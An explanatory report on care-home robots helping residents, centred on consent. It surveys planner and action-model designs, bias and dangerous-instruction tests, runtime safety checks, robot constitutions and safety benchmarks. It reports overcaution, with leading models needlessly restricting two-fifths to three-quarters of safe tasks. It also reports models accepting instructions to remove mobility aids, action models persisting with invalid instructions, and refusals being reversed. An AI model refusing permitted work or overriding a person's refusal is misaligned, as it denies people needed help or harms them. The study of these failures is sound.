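When the resident pulls her arm away, the robot's sensors record what she does but not why she does it. The force sensors measure the strength and direction of the pull, the camera records her elbow moving back, and the microphone records a sound that speech software may transcribe as "no".

She may be refusing lunch, but she may also have a sore wrist, be frightened of the machine, want to pick up her glasses first, or be losing her balance. The pull could produce much the same readings in each case, yet letting go at once is right if she is refusing and dangerous if she is falling. Her words help, though "no" could also mean "not that arm".

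Software can guess from a person's face and voice whether they are in pain or afraid, but the guess may depend more on their age than on how they feel. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 61,200 responses from models that judge images, and found that telling the models a person's age produced answers in line with stereotypes about older adults. A model that associates old age with confusion could misread an older person's clear refusal as confusion.

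Consent is harder to infer than pain or fear, because it depends on what a person has understood and whether she feels free to say no. If she lets the robot take her arm, she may have agreed, may not understand what is happening, or may be too frightened to move. A refusal detector could register nothing in all three cases, so the lack of a detected refusal is not evidence of consent, and a designer who treats it as permission is deciding for her. Asking her is usually better than guessing, provided that she can answer and the robot waits long enough for her reply.

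## How the planning model chooses what to do to a person

Once the care-home robot has detected the resident in her chair, its software has to choose whether to take her arm, ask her again or go away. In many recent robots, a planning model makes this choice. This is a language model or vision-language model that turns an instruction and a scene into a sequence of steps. A second model then produces the movements. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that many humanoids use this two-model design.

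### From instruction to movement

Google DeepMind released one such system, Gemini Robotics 2, on 30 July 2026. Its planning model is called Gemini Robotics ER 2, where ER stands for "embodied reasoning". The movements come from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. As Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, explains, the planner observes the room, works out the steps, coordinates with the VLA and tracks progress until the task is done. A robot built this way would handle the lunch instruction roughly as follows:

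1. The care assistant says "bring her to lunch", and the planner receives the words along with live video and sound.
2. The planner writes out steps, such as going to the chair, announcing lunch, taking the resident's forearm, helping her up and walking with her.
3. For each movement, it calls the VLA as a tool. It sends a short instruction, such as "take hold of her left forearm", much as one program calls a function in another.
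4. The VLA turns that instruction and the camera images into movements of the robot's arm and fingers.
5. The planner checks the video to see whether the step worked, then moves on, tries again or changes the plan.

Developers decide which tools the planner can call. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that these can include a VLA or a navigation program. It also explains that developers can stream video, audio or text into the planner, and that the planner can work on the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

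According to Google, the planner can take in sound, while the VLA works from images and language. If the resident says "no", only the planner receives the word, and the VLA will keep closing the robot's hand until the planner sends a different instruction. The VLA might react if it sees her arm pulling away, but only if its training included something similar.

Other developers divide the work in the same way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes Harness VLA, a research system in which a language model sends structured calls to simple movement routines and to a VLA whose training is complete. The humanoid maker Figure, working with OpenAI, showed a robot responding to a man who asked for something to eat. The robot gave him an apple and then explained its choice.

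A planner can also work without a VLA. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) shows Google's general-purpose model Argon making a simple robotic arm stand a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it. Argon chooses from a menu of commands such as "look at", "grasp", "place" and "move until contact". The grasp command takes a position and two angles, and doesn't specify whether the object is a mug or a wrist. Google built the demonstration for objects on a table, but a care robot with the same menu would treat a wrist differently only if the model had reasoned about the difference before sending the command.

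Google has since offered a quicker model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for general-purpose robotics in a developer post. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, cites the post, and Rachman and colleagues link to it when they write of the "astonishing ability" of general-purpose models to run robots. Kumari (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model*, describes Hydrogen as built for fast execution, whereas Argon is for complex reasoning. Speed matters to the resident because if the planner takes three seconds to respond to her "no", the hand stays on her arm for that long.

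### The SayCan rule

An older system, SayCan, makes the choice easier to see because it used an explicit rule. SayCan dates from 2022 and gave a robot a fixed menu of skills. For each skill, a language model estimated how likely it was to help with the instruction, and a separate learned estimate gave the chance that the robot could complete it from where it was. The robot then carried out the skill with the highest product:

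score = probability that the skill helps × probability that it succeeds

Suppose that the resident has just said no, and that the robot has three skills to choose from. The numbers are invented.

| Skill | Helps | Succeeds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take her arm | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Ask again | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Leave and tell the care assistant | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.098 |

The robot takes her arm. It would ask again instead only if the language model's helpfulness score for asking were above 0.47 (0.45 ÷ 0.95), almost as high as the score for taking her arm.

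The rule has no term for what she wants. "Helps" means that the skill helps get her to lunch, and "succeeds" means that the robot completes the movement. Her resistance could affect the score only by making the movement less likely to succeed. If she pulled hard enough to reduce the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5, the score for taking her arm would fall to 0.25 and the robot would ask again. If a frailer resident said the same thing but could not pull as hard, the robot would still take her arm.

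The language model was trained on a great deal of writing about how people treat each other, so it would plausibly lower its estimate for taking her arm if its input included her refusal. Inner Monologue, from the same year, describes a system that adds written feedback, such as a description of the scene, before the model makes its next choice. If the feedback read "the resident said no and pulled away", the model might rate taking her arm at 0.1 and asking again at 0.5. The scores would then be 0.09 and 0.475, and the robot would ask again. The formula is the same with or without the feedback, so the result depends on whether someone designed the robot to report her refusal and on how much weight the model gives it.

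### Where her wishes could enter today

ER 2's planner generates its steps and tool calls directly, and Google does not describe it as multiplying two probabilities. An engineer therefore has no formula in which to include the resident's wishes. Those wishes could still influence the choice through the prompt, the training data or the text that the model writes while reasoning.

The prompt is the easiest of these to change. A developer could instruct the planner to let go and report back whenever a resident says no. One of Rao's sample prompts contains a similar precaution for an object. Argon, which is controlling a Boston Dynamics Spot, must check that the robot's foot is centred on the pedal of a rubbish bin before stepping on it, and must have two further agents verify the foot and the hand. A care home could require a check that the resident has agreed before the robot touches her, but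 the planner would still have to recognise her agreement, which is harder than seeing whether a foot is on a pedal.

Training data has more effect on the VLA. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Google trained the model specifically for every task in its demonstration video, using human remote control, video examples and simulations. If the people in such examples always let the robot take their arm, the training data contains no demonstration of letting go. Teaching the VLA to let go would mean recording or simulating many refusals, including quiet ones.

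The third possibility is the reasoning text. Google DeepMind (2025) presented an earlier VLA, Gemini Robotics 1.5, as one that thinks before it acts and shows its process, and the technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists explicit reasoning about safety violations among the system's protections. A planner could write "she has said no, so I should release her arm" before its next call, and staff could read the text afterwards. But it could also write "she seems confused, so I will help her anyway". The text is also only another output of the model, so it doesn't prove how the robot actually moved.

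An engineer could add an explicit term by having the software estimate the chance that she accepts each action and multiply that action's score by it. If the chance is 0.2 for the robot taking her arm and 0.9 for another question, the scores in the table would become 0.09 and about 0.26. But the estimate would come from the same uncertain readings of her face, voice and movements that the robot already has, and because the terms are multiplied, a useful enough action could still score highest after she had clearly refused it.

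### Prejudice and dangerous instructions

More information about a person can also lead a planner to treat her worse. Azeem and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the SayCan rule. They assumed the robot could complete every action, so the choice depended only on how the language model scored each one.

The researchers wrote 16 prompts based on tasks that roboticists study. In nine of them, the robot assigns a value to one person, such as how far away to stand, how much to trust her, how urgently to rescue her or how great a security risk she is. In the other seven, it chooses between two people, such as which hotel guest to help with luggage. The researchers then varied the gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age in the descriptions, and compared the probabilities that the models gave to each answer. For prompts with two people, they ran both orders and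 averaged the results, because a model might favour whoever is mentioned first.

The groups that the models labelled untrustworthy included "gypsy" and "mute" people, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. The researchers deliberately included some offensive terms because people will use them with a robot that accepts ordinary speech. They also included characteristics irrelevant to the task, to test what happens when a developer gives the model all the robot's data about a person.

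In a separate test, Azeem and colleagues gave models free-form instructions, some of them dangerous, violent or unlawful. The models accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids and to carry out acts of sexual predation, as well as wrongly worded instructions that would cause an accident. The researchers concluded that every model they tested failed. Under the safety framework they use, a system that fails is unsafe to deploy until someone finds and deals with the cause.

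The instruction about mobility aids is the most relevant to a care home because it can look harmless. If a robot tidies a resident's walking frame from beside her armchair into a cupboard, it never touches her, but she can no longer leave the room. A planner that checks only whether it is about to touch someone would not detect this harm.

In these tests the models produced only text and no robot moved, so a model that accepted an instruction to take someone's walking frame might still be unable to carry it out. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better at refusing. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, says that a system using Argon resisted far more attempts to induce dangerous actions than ER 2 did, though the test is Google's own.

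It is less clear that discrimination has declined. The 2026 studies of age stereotypes and of yielding to pedestrians suggest that it persists in some newer systems, but they tested other tasks. The use of live video since 2024 could even make discrimination harder to prevent. Azeem and colleagues had to describe a person's characteristics in the prompt, and a developer worried about prejudice could leave them out. A planner that receives live video can detect that the resident is old, and a developer can't remove that information by editing the prompt.

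### When the instruction contradicts the scene

Even a planner that treats the resident fairly has to act through the VLA. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested what eight VLAs do when an instruction makes no sense in the scene. The researchers created 1,413 faulty instructions by changing those in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. Some contradicted themselves, some named an object that wasn't there, some gave the wrong location for an object, and some asked for something physically impossible. The researchers compared each run with a run by the same VLA, from the same starting position, on the valid version of the task.

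A VLA that understood the problem would presumably stop or do something else. Instead, most of them often completed the original task as if nobody had changed the instruction:

| VLA | Completed the valid task | Completed the original task despite a faulty instruction | Approach to the original target in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 64.0% |
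| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 70.2% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 68.8% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 74.1% |
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% |

The eight models completed the original task in an average of 70% of runs when the instruction contradicted itself and 64% when it named something missing. If this carried over to a care home, a robot sent to fetch a resident who had already left her room might take the arm of whoever was sitting in her chair.

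OpenVLA seems to do best, since it completed the original task in only 22.5% of the faulty runs, but failing to complete a task is different from refusing it. The last column covers runs in which a VLA failed with the faulty instruction after succeeding with the valid one. It shows how far the robot's hand moved towards the original target, as a percentage of how far it moved in the successful run. For OpenVLA this was 68.7%, so the arm typically still went most of the way and then failed, perhaps because it missed its grip. Hou and colleagues call this "Failed Persistence". The movements in these runs were also only 13% to 37% weaker on average. If someone sitting where the target is had refused, a robot that reached for her would not be respecting her refusal, even if it missed.

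The researchers also report that the first 20 actions of these failed runs closely resembled those of the successful ones. This is weaker evidence, because all the runs start from the same position and the hand can't move far in 20 actions. The failed runs also varied a lot, and in some the VLA did move away from the original task.

Telling the VLAs to check the instruction first, and to stop if something was wrong, did not reliably help. With this prompt, π0-FAST's completion rate fell by 20.8 percentage points on faulty tasks but by 38.8 points on valid ones, so the prompt seems to have disrupted its performance in general. None of the eight VLAs changed in the intended direction on all four measures of how the arm moved. A care home should therefore not expect a VLA to stop just because its instruction includes "stop if she objects".

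The tests involved simulated objects, not people, and a factual contradiction differs from a refusal. The VLAs also had no planner above them and no way to reply that something was wrong. In a two-model robot, the planner is supposed to notice the problem and send a new instruction. The results are therefore mainly evidence that the planner cannot rely on the VLA to notice the problem.

### What current planners can do unaided

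Planners can now manage long sequences of ordinary tasks with objects. Parada says ER 2 can direct tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and can correct itself if a step fails. In one example, a humanoid called Apollo 2 walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a green bin on the bottom shelf.

It is harder to establish how often the robots succeed at such tasks. Google's announcement of Gemini Robotics 2 gives no success rates for them, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that, by the company's own figures, the robots are slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. Google trained the model for every task in its video, so the video is little evidence of how well the model would do at tasks it had not practised.

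Some evidence comes from the next version, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced on 10 November. According to UA.News, Google tested it on more than 200 tasks and found success rates 30% to 100% higher than those of the previous version. A success rate can double only if it was 50% or lower, so the older version must have failed at least half the time on some tasks. The new version assembled car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. Another company, Generalist, claims an average of 99% for its GEN-1 model on simple physical tasks where earlier models managed 64%. All of these figures come from the makers, and the car-part and simple physical tasks involved objects, which cannot refuse as a person can.

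Planners are worse at judging how a task is going. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 placed video frames in the correct one of five bands of progress 57.4% of the time, where random guessing would give about 20%. It was better at finding the moment of an important event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A one-second error may be tolerable when pouring coffee, but it is a long time for a robot to keep hold of someone who is pulling away. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on cloud servers, which adds delay.

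Other models have similar trouble. Li and colleagues cite a test called FailBench, in which 13 detectors built on vision-language models judged whether a robot had succeeded at handling an object. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A planner can also measure its progress correctly but miss part of what the task requires. In another study that Li and colleagues discuss, about a quarter of the failed runs involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. For example, the instruction "Bring her to lunch" omits the condition that she should be willing to come. A planner that measures progress by how close she is to the dining room will count pulling her out of her chair as progress.

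A current planner could therefore probably get a suitable robot to the resident's room, have it announce lunch and notice that she was still sitting. None of these results shows that it could work out why she hadn't got up, or that it would let go of her arm in time. Hansen and Xu report that Google's ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes only once the area is clear, so a robot using that system might not reach her arm at all. To help her out of her chair, the robot would need an exception to that behaviour, and somebody would have to decide when the exception applied.

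## How written rules and refusals limit the robot

Any exception that lets a robot touch the resident is also a rule. How well it protects her depends on what information it uses, when the robot checks it and which actions it can stop. If the robot checks the rule only when it receives the lunch instruction, the rule can't protect her once its hand is closing on her arm.

### Asimov's laws

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. Isaac Asimov set out his three laws in "Runaround", a story of 1942. In paraphrase:

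1. A robot must not harm a human, or let a human come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey humans, unless that would break the first law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that would break the first or second law.

In the story, a robot on Mercury has orders to fetch fuel from a dangerous place. The second law sends it towards the fuel and the third sends it back, so it runs in circles until a human deliberately walks into the same danger and the first law overrides the other two.

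The resident's case also shows that the second law doesn't rank one human's order above another's. The care assistant has ordered the robot to bring the resident, and the resident has ordered it to let go. The first law could settle the conflict, but only if somebody has already worked out whether a bruise or a missed lunch is the greater harm.

For decades engineers also had no way to put such laws into a machine. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall that roboticists complained in 2009 that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Engineers therefore built their first working rules in other forms.

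### Testing an action before allowing it

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed what he called an ethical governor for armed military robots in the late 2000s. It sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack. It holds a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and a list of obligations that come with the mission. The governor allows lethal force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it. It then weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military value of the target, and looks for a weapon and an aim that would do less damage. In one simulated demonstration, the governor blocked a drone's attack on enemy fighters because they were gathered in a cemetery.

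The default is the most useful part of this design for a care home, because a robot with such a governor would touch a resident only if something required it and nothing forbade it. But the governor relies on labels such as "cemetery" and "fighter" supplied by other software or a human. If a label is wrong, the governor will correctly apply its rules for a situation the robot isn't in.

In 2014, Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and his colleagues tried a different approach, a "consequence engine" that simulates each action the robot could take next and predicts what would happen to the robot and anyone nearby. If some actions are safer for a human than others, the robot picks the safest one, even at a risk to itself. In the experiment, small robots played the humans and headed for a "hole" in the floor. The robot with the engine could save one by moving into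 its path and making it turn away.

When one "human" was in danger, the robot saved it every time. When two were in danger, it lost both in 14 of 33 runs, saved one in most of the others, and occasionally saved both. It failed because it kept recalculating and switching between them until it was too late to save either, much as Asimov's robot ran in circles.

A rule that made the robot stick to its first choice would have saved more of them. The same rule would be dangerous in the resident's room, because a robot that has started to help her up should reconsider as soon as she pulls away. The engine also predicts only what its simulation contains. Winfield's simulation contained positions and collisions, so it could have predicted that a person would fall but not that she would feel humiliated.

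### A constraint in formal logic

Formal logic allows software to check a rule without interpreting any English. Temporal logic, the type that suits robots, has operators for time. G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment", and numbers in brackets limit either one to a period in seconds. Let r stand for "she has refused", h for "the robot is holding her" and f for "she is falling". An invented constraint for the lunch case is:

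G( r → F[0, 0.5] G[0, 60] ( ¬h ∨ f ) )

The formula means that whenever she has refused, a minute must begin within half a second in which, at every moment, either the robot is not holding her (¬h) or (∨) she is falling (f). The second G prevents the robot from satisfying the constraint by letting go for an instant and taking hold again, and f allows it to catch her if she falls.

A runtime check, which is separate software that tests each proposed action against fixed constraints, could enforce this regardless of the planner's reasoning. It would open the robot's hand in time, then block any new grip for a minute unless she fell. But r comes from the robot's refusal detector, so if the detector misses a refusal, the check will let the robot keep holding her and report no violation.

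One remedy is to let the check return "undecided". *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a robot for work on the Moon whose checks do this when a measurement is inconclusive. Over 2,177 actions, only 0.26% of the conclusive judgments disagreed with the simulator's record of what had happened. However, the checks reached a conclusion on 68% of attempts to pick something up and on only 41% of attempts to remove something. An undecided question stays open until the robot has taken another measurement. On the Moon this takes time, but in the resident's room someone must also decide what the robot does with its hand in the meantime. Treating "undecided" as a refusal seems the better choice, except when the resident may be falling.

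A runtime check can also override a human operator's commands. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter for a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. An operator controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset, and the filter corrects commands that would bring the hand too near the wrong switch. If the filter stops the hand, the operator can't restart the movement by continuing to send the same command. A care robot could use the same principle after a refusal, so that an operator couldn't override the refusal by repeating the command.

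*LEASH* (2026) applies runtime checks to robots that run on general-purpose language models. Its planner and three separate gates all follow one safety policy, and it reports fewer hazards on a test of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. Sharing a policy prevents the planner and the gates from following different rules. It also means that if the policy doesn't cover walking frames, none of the gates will stop the robot from putting one in a cupboard.

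### Robot constitutions

Language models have removed the difficulty that roboticists complained about in 2009. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model must consult before the robot acts. Using one can be as simple as putting the rules at the start of the model's prompt. The model then receives an image, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction, and answers whether the instruction breaks the rules. In tests by Sermanet and colleagues, it could also give a reason, cite the rule and suggest a safer instruction.

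People can write a constitution by hand, but they will not think of every danger in a kitchen. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore generated rules from pictures:

1. They took ordinary frames from videos of everyday tasks, filmed by mobile robots and by people wearing head cameras.
2. A model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change.
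3. Gemini then described jobs the robot might be doing there, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
4. A merging program went through the long list and kept a rule only if it added something new and did not conflict with the rest.

Gemini wrote questions about whether an action would make an injury more or less likely, using 338,265 injury cases that American emergency departments recorded in 2023. The generated constitutions came only from the pictures, but they still improved the answers to these questions.

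The researchers also used a language model to amend rules automatically. The model invents a case in which a rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats until it finds no more such cases or reaches a set number of rounds. Asimov's first law, read literally, would forbid a robot surgeon from cutting a patient open to save his life, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

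To score each constitution, the researchers measured how often the model's verdict matched human judgments of whether an instruction was undesirable. They did this once with the model in its normal state and once after telling it to treat good as bad while still obeying its constitution. The second test shows how much of the good behaviour comes from the written rules and how much from the model. These are some of the results:

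| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended 10 times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32, amended 5 times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
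| 128 rules from images, amended 10 times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline figure of 84.3% is an average of the two tests. With a normal model, the winning constitution improved on having none by only 4.1 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that the model without a constitution was at a disadvantage, because it had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable. The gain was large when the model's own values were reversed, so a constitution seems more useful as a safeguard against a bad model than as guidance for a good one.

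Amending the rules did not always help either. It raised the average for the 32 image rules by 11.9 points but lowered the average for Asimov's laws by 7.4. Length is also a problem. A robot that has to process nearly 300,000 characters before each action will respond slowly, and care-home managers will not read that much text. A constitution of only 12,545 characters still averaged 82.3%.

In a live demonstration, a model applied such rules very literally. It correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but it also objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items.

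Some of the generated rules address the resident's problem directly. One constitution includes "I should communicate clearly and obtain consent before performing any actions". But it doesn't specify whose consent counts, and it also requires the robot to follow instructions carefully. A model could treat the care assistant's request as sufficient consent.

Even a well-written constitution cannot stop a dangerous action by itself, because other software has to act on the model's answer. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate, guarded "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reaches the robot's body, but they did not build the full system. They tested a second check on seven commands that would have made a self-driving vehicle do something dangerous. Without a constitution or special prompting, the check caught five, and several versions with more help caught all seven.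 The test included no safe commands, so a check that blocked everything would also have caught all seven.

### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

The test questions in that study became the first version of ASIMOV, a benchmark named after the writer. For the second, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested models available in September 2025 on three kinds of material:

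- Written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, 319 in all. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. When the question was how a particular action would change the risk, the best score was 74%.
- Generated videos of accidents, 287 in all. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points worse at recognising risks in video than in text. The models also had to name the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average, and within half a second in 56% of the videos.
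- Images paired with a limit on the robot's body, such as a maximum load, 164 in all. The model had to point to objects that the robot could handle safely. The best model broke the limit in 38.6% of cases and the worst in 75%.

A care robot takes physical actions based on live video, so the weaker results are the relevant ones. A model may be able to explain in writing that frail people bruise easily and still misjudge whether its own grip will hurt someone.

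Google introduced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It tests the planner as the supervisor of a VLA. Parada says it covers refusing unsafe tool calls, predicting whether a task is possible and asking for human help when uncertain, and Hansen and Xu add monitoring the surroundings. This benchmark is closer to the resident's case, because the planner must decide whether a movement should happen at all. Google's launch posts give no ASIMOV-Agentic scores in their text and refer to a separate safety report. The posts claim that ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

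*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which surveys such tests, says the benchmark covers decisions about load, reach and whether to stop or continue. But it finds that timed faults and sudden disturbances are missing, and that nobody yet measures the total time from danger to response on real robots. The lack of sudden disturbances is a serious omission because a resident pulling her arm away is one.

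A good score on ASIMOV-Agentic would not show that a robot was fit for a particular care home either. *ARC* (2026) argues that the benchmark tests a model under test conditions and does not certify the whole machine or decide what a given robot may do at a given site. *ARC* is promoting its own scheme to fill that gap, but the point is sound. Google seems to agree at least in part. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, it compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), goes further and tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, with healthcare as its first example. Such work would probably include helping a frail resident out of a chair.

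### Refusing too little and refusing too much

In 2024, SafeAgentBench gave agents built on language models hazardous household tasks in a simulator, and even the most cautious agent refused only about a tenth of them. Newer planners refuse far more. In *Refusals That Bend* (Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026), ER 2, working under a safety constitution, refused 846 (75%) of 1,121 instructions that earlier researchers had labelled unsafe. That count is fairly generous because it includes plans that replaced the task with a safer one or removed the hazard. Lin and colleagues were also able to reverse 20.2% of the refusals.

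A robot that refused every instruction would have scored 100% on that test. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes safe tasks and more ways to respond. The benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. The model must choose to proceed, proceed with precautions, refuse or ask for missing information. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a human. A decision counts as correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies the right hazard and proposes a workable next step.

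These are some of the results for single images:

| Model | Fully correct decisions | Harmful tasks it would carry out | Safe tasks it needlessly restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 0.4% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 18.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% | 0.0% | 17.4% |

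The leading models almost never agreed to a task they should have refused, but they restricted between two-fifths and three-quarters of safe tasks. In a care home, a robot could refuse to bring a resident a glass of water because she might spill it. Staff who face such refusals several times a day will look for a way to loosen the rules, including the necessary ones.

The last column somewhat overstates the problem because it counts any response except proceeding. Asking a resident "Shall I help you up?" when she was obviously willing takes a few seconds and is good manners. Refusing to help her to the toilet is much more serious, but the figure combines the two.

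Safety training improved the small Qwen model on single images but made it far too cautious on sequences. There, the trained model accepted no harmful tasks, but it restricted 71.9% of the safe ones, up from 47.4%. It also called a human in 55.6% of the cases it could have fixed by itself, up from 7.1%, so a robot running it would be little help to a care home that is short of staff.

GPT-6 Astra's handling failed in 27.1% of the sequences where it had correctly decided to take precautions and identified the hazard. A planner with this fault might recognise that a resident is unsteady, decide to help her carefully, and then propose a step that doesn't keep her from falling. The tests used computer-generated images and videos and no robot moved, so the results measure judgment but not the delays and physical errors of a real machine.

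### Why injury is easier to test than dignity or fairness

A benchmark needs cases with known answers, and hospitals supply them for injuries. A burn is recorded with a diagnosis code and a cause, and the patient usually agrees that it was harmful. There is no comparable national record of people who felt humiliated by a machine, for example because it undressed them with the door open.

The usual way of checking the answers makes this worse. Jindal and colleagues asked five people to judge each injury scenario and threw out the scenarios on which they disagreed too much. This is sensible for deciding whether a pill could poison a toddler, but for dignity it would remove many of the cases that most need a rule, because people differ over whether a robot should wash someone, use her first name or wake her for a meal. Even if all five agreed, the resident might feel differently. Two women could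 receive the same wash, and one might be relieved that no stranger had to see her while the other was mortified, so the correct label would be different for each.

Sermanet and colleagues measured desirability partly to cover preferences as well as injuries, and they accept that desirability varies between individuals. In their demonstration, the model rejected cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. They treat this as a moral judgment on which people differ and recommend that each community amend its own constitution. In a care home, the community would presumably include managers, staff, families and residents, and these groups may want different amendments.

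Fairness is also difficult because a rule that the robot consults before each movement examines only one action at a time. Such a rule cannot detect that the robot waits ten seconds for one resident to answer and three seconds for another, because each wait may be acceptable by itself. Testers can find these differences through comparisons like those of Azeem and colleagues, or by studying records from many encounters.

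Designers can turn some of what dignity requires into rules that software can check, such as "knock and wait for an answer" and "never move a walking frame out of its owner's reach". These rules are worth having because they would prevent some wrongs. But they leave out a good deal, since a robot could follow both and still take a resident to lunch against her will.

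## How contact and force on the body are limited

A robot that follows a rule such as "knock and wait for an answer" still needs limits on how fast it may approach the resident's chair and how hard it may grip her arm. Engineers usually take those limits from factory standards. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, includes a method for limiting the force of contact. A 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, adopted that method. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), the revision left the calculation unchanged but allows only a particular application, not a robot itself, to count as collaborative. A robot that has worked safely in a care home's laundry would therefore need a new assessment before it worked at a bedside.

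Two methods in these standards matter most for the resident. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people that it can stop before touching them. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people, but only at speeds low enough that the contact should not hurt.

### Keeping a distance

If the speeds stay constant, the separation formula is:

minimum distance = human speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + stopping distance + margins

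The reaction time runs from when a person comes within range of the sensors to when the robot starts to brake. The stopping time and stopping distance cover the braking itself. The person may keep walking during both periods, so the formula multiplies her speed by the sum of the reaction and stopping times. The margins allow for errors in the measured positions and for how far someone can reach in before the sensors detect her. Marvel and Norcross's *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* describes this monitoring as a job for observing systems outside the robot. A factory can install these around a fixed workplace more easily than a care home can install them in every bedroom.

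Suppose that a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop, and that the margins come to 0.2 m. The person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed that the standards assume for a walking adult. The result then depends on the reaction time:

| Reaction time | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Braking and margins | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.35 m | 1.09 m |
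| 0.5 s | 1.28 m | 0.50 m | 0.35 m | 2.13 m |
| 1.0 s | 2.08 m | 1.00 m | 0.35 m | 3.43 m |

A delay of a tenth of a second is realistic for conventional safety equipment. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) put a light curtain across the open side of a humanoid's workspace. By their figures, the signal normally takes about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds to reach the robot through a safety controller and a radio link. A model on a remote server needs closer to half a second. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) allows half a second for one of its stop rules because of the round trip to the server.

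If a large model takes one second to react, the robot has to stay 3.43 m away from a person, which in many bedrooms would keep it at the door. Slowing the robot down would help only partly, because the person could walk 1.6 m of that distance during the model's delay. The sensible design uses a fast, separate sensor to stop the robot and the slow model to plan.

Even at 1.09 m, a robot is too far away to help anyone out of a chair. It has to come closer, and then the limits on force apply.

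### Limiting the force of a collision

The force method converts the force a body part can tolerate into a maximum speed for the robot. Zanella and colleagues derive it in four steps:

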